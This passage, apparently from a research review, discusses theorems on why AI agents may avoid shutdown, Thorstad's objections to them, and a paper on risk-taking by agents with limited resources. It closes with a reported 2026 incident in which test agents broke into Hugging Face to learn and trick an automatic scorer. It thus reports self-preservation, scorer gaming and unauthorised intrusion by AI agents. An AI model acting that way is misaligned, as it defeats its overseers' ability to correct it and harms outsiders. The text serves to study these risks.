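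4. The swap affects only states that the agent never saw in training, so the new goal fits the training data just as well as the old one.

If n states are suitable for the swap, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This fraction is 90% when n = 9 and 99% when n = 99.

A state is suitable if its expected number of visits, discounted for delay, is above 1. If nothing is random and the agent can stay in the state once it arrives, suitable states can be up to 22 steps away with γ = 0.9 and up to 459 steps away with γ = 0.99. A more patient agent, with a higher γ, is more careful about lava, but as with the keypad, patience has a worse effect here.

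The theorem doesn't cover an agent that collects a single reward when it reaches its goal and then stops, because step 3 requires repeated rewards. Such an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown only until it reaches the goal. An agent that earns reward for every time step at its goal, as in contrastive reinforcement learning, has a reason to avoid shutdown for as long as it runs.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, every goal that fits its training is equally likely, rewards are never negative, and the new situation doesn't lead back to any state seen in training. They also assume that the shutdown state did not appear in training. If training had included shutdown and rewarded it, the swap in step 2 would not be possible, which suggests that designers should include shutdown in training.

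### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that such theorems support the larger fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. He points out that wanting something doesn't mean being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help with most people's goals, but few people rob banks. To support that fear, a theorem would have to show that agents seek power strongly enough to accept a catastrophe for everyone else. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which an agent might do without seeking power over anybody.

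Thorstad also objects to counting goals, because a count leaves out how likely each goal is, given what the designers do. A person who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of assigning values to these four actions favour something other than helping, but this gives no reason to expect a person with ordinary morals to harm her.

Thorstad's Dreamland Problem is an objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland has 900 states and the rest of the world has 100, the agent's favourite state is in Dreamland under about 90% of randomly chosen goals. By the counting argument, most agents would go there and stay, which would give designers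 an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a sensible agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same, the argument fails, and counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

These objections weaken the case for the fraction n/(n + 1) more than the case for the basic incentive. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer the complaint about designers by considering only goals that fit the training data, but they have no evidence that all such goals are equally likely. The gridworld example doesn't need that assumption, because the robot's goal is known and disabling the off switch raises its chance of reaching it.

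Thorstad also objects that the theorems cover only agents with little moral understanding or motivation. This is a fair objection to a claim about all advanced AI, but it is weaker here because a reward for reaching a goal doesn't include anyone else's welfare. An agent could still have learned to care about others from another part of its training. Thorstad is also right that resisting shutdown isn't a catastrophe in itself. It becomes one only if the operator had a good reason to shut the agent down.

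### Taking risks when there is little left to lose

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an agent benefits from its own survival, how cautious it is depends on how much it has left to lose. The agent has a budget, such as money, energy or a user's patience. Rewards add to the budget, losses reduce it, and the run ends when it reaches zero. The agent maximises its total reward and has no built-in preference for risk.

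Three kinds of behaviour can provably result, depending on the agent's budget and how much time is left. With a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the highest average reward. With a small budget and a lot of time left, it tends to choose whatever lets it continue operating, even if that means less reward. With a small budget and little time left, it gambles, ignoring how bad the worst outcome is because it can't lose more than it has.

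In one example, an AI assistant loses its user if the user's satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant can choose between three kinds of answer.

| Answer | Possible results | Average | Average with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is normally best. But on the last round with 10 points left, the assistant can lose only 10 points whether the result is −20 or −100, so it picks the very detailed answer, which fails less often than the moderate one but does far more damage when it fails.

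A larger penalty doesn't help. If the penalty for the worst result were a million points instead of 100, the assistant would still lose only its last 10. The designer could instead reward the safe answer, asking for more detail, which would have to earn more than 9 points. This works only because asking for more detail can never lead to the bad result. If every action could lead to that result, no change to the rewards could rule it out.

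An agent trained only to reach a goal is in a similar position, because no outcome is worse for it than missing the goal. Suppose the original gridworld robot starts with only four steps left. The long route takes more steps than that, so the robot can reach the goal only by the short one, which now succeeds 73% of the time and ends in the lava 8% of the time. With no deadline, the robot would have taken the long route, with a 1% risk of ending in the lava. A deadline can thus make an agent take greater risks with its own survival, and it would give no more weight to the safety of anyone in its way.

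Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest giving the agent a longer planning horizon so that it has more to lose. In one of their simulations, the agent stopped taking the risky action at a horizon between 100 and 200 steps. But an agent that values its future more also has more reason to avoid being switched off. Their results assume a single resource and an agent that knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly, so real agents may behave less predictably.

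### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

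In this real case, the agents harmed an outsider, Hugging Face, while their goal remained within reach, and many of them expected the harm to help them reach it. The case doesn't show how often goal pursuit leads to such harm, because the investigation covered one week of a known incident and had no comparison group, such as similar agents trained with a penalty for break-ins. It also doesn't show which part of the agents' training was responsible. Self-preservation can't explain everything they did, since some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others.
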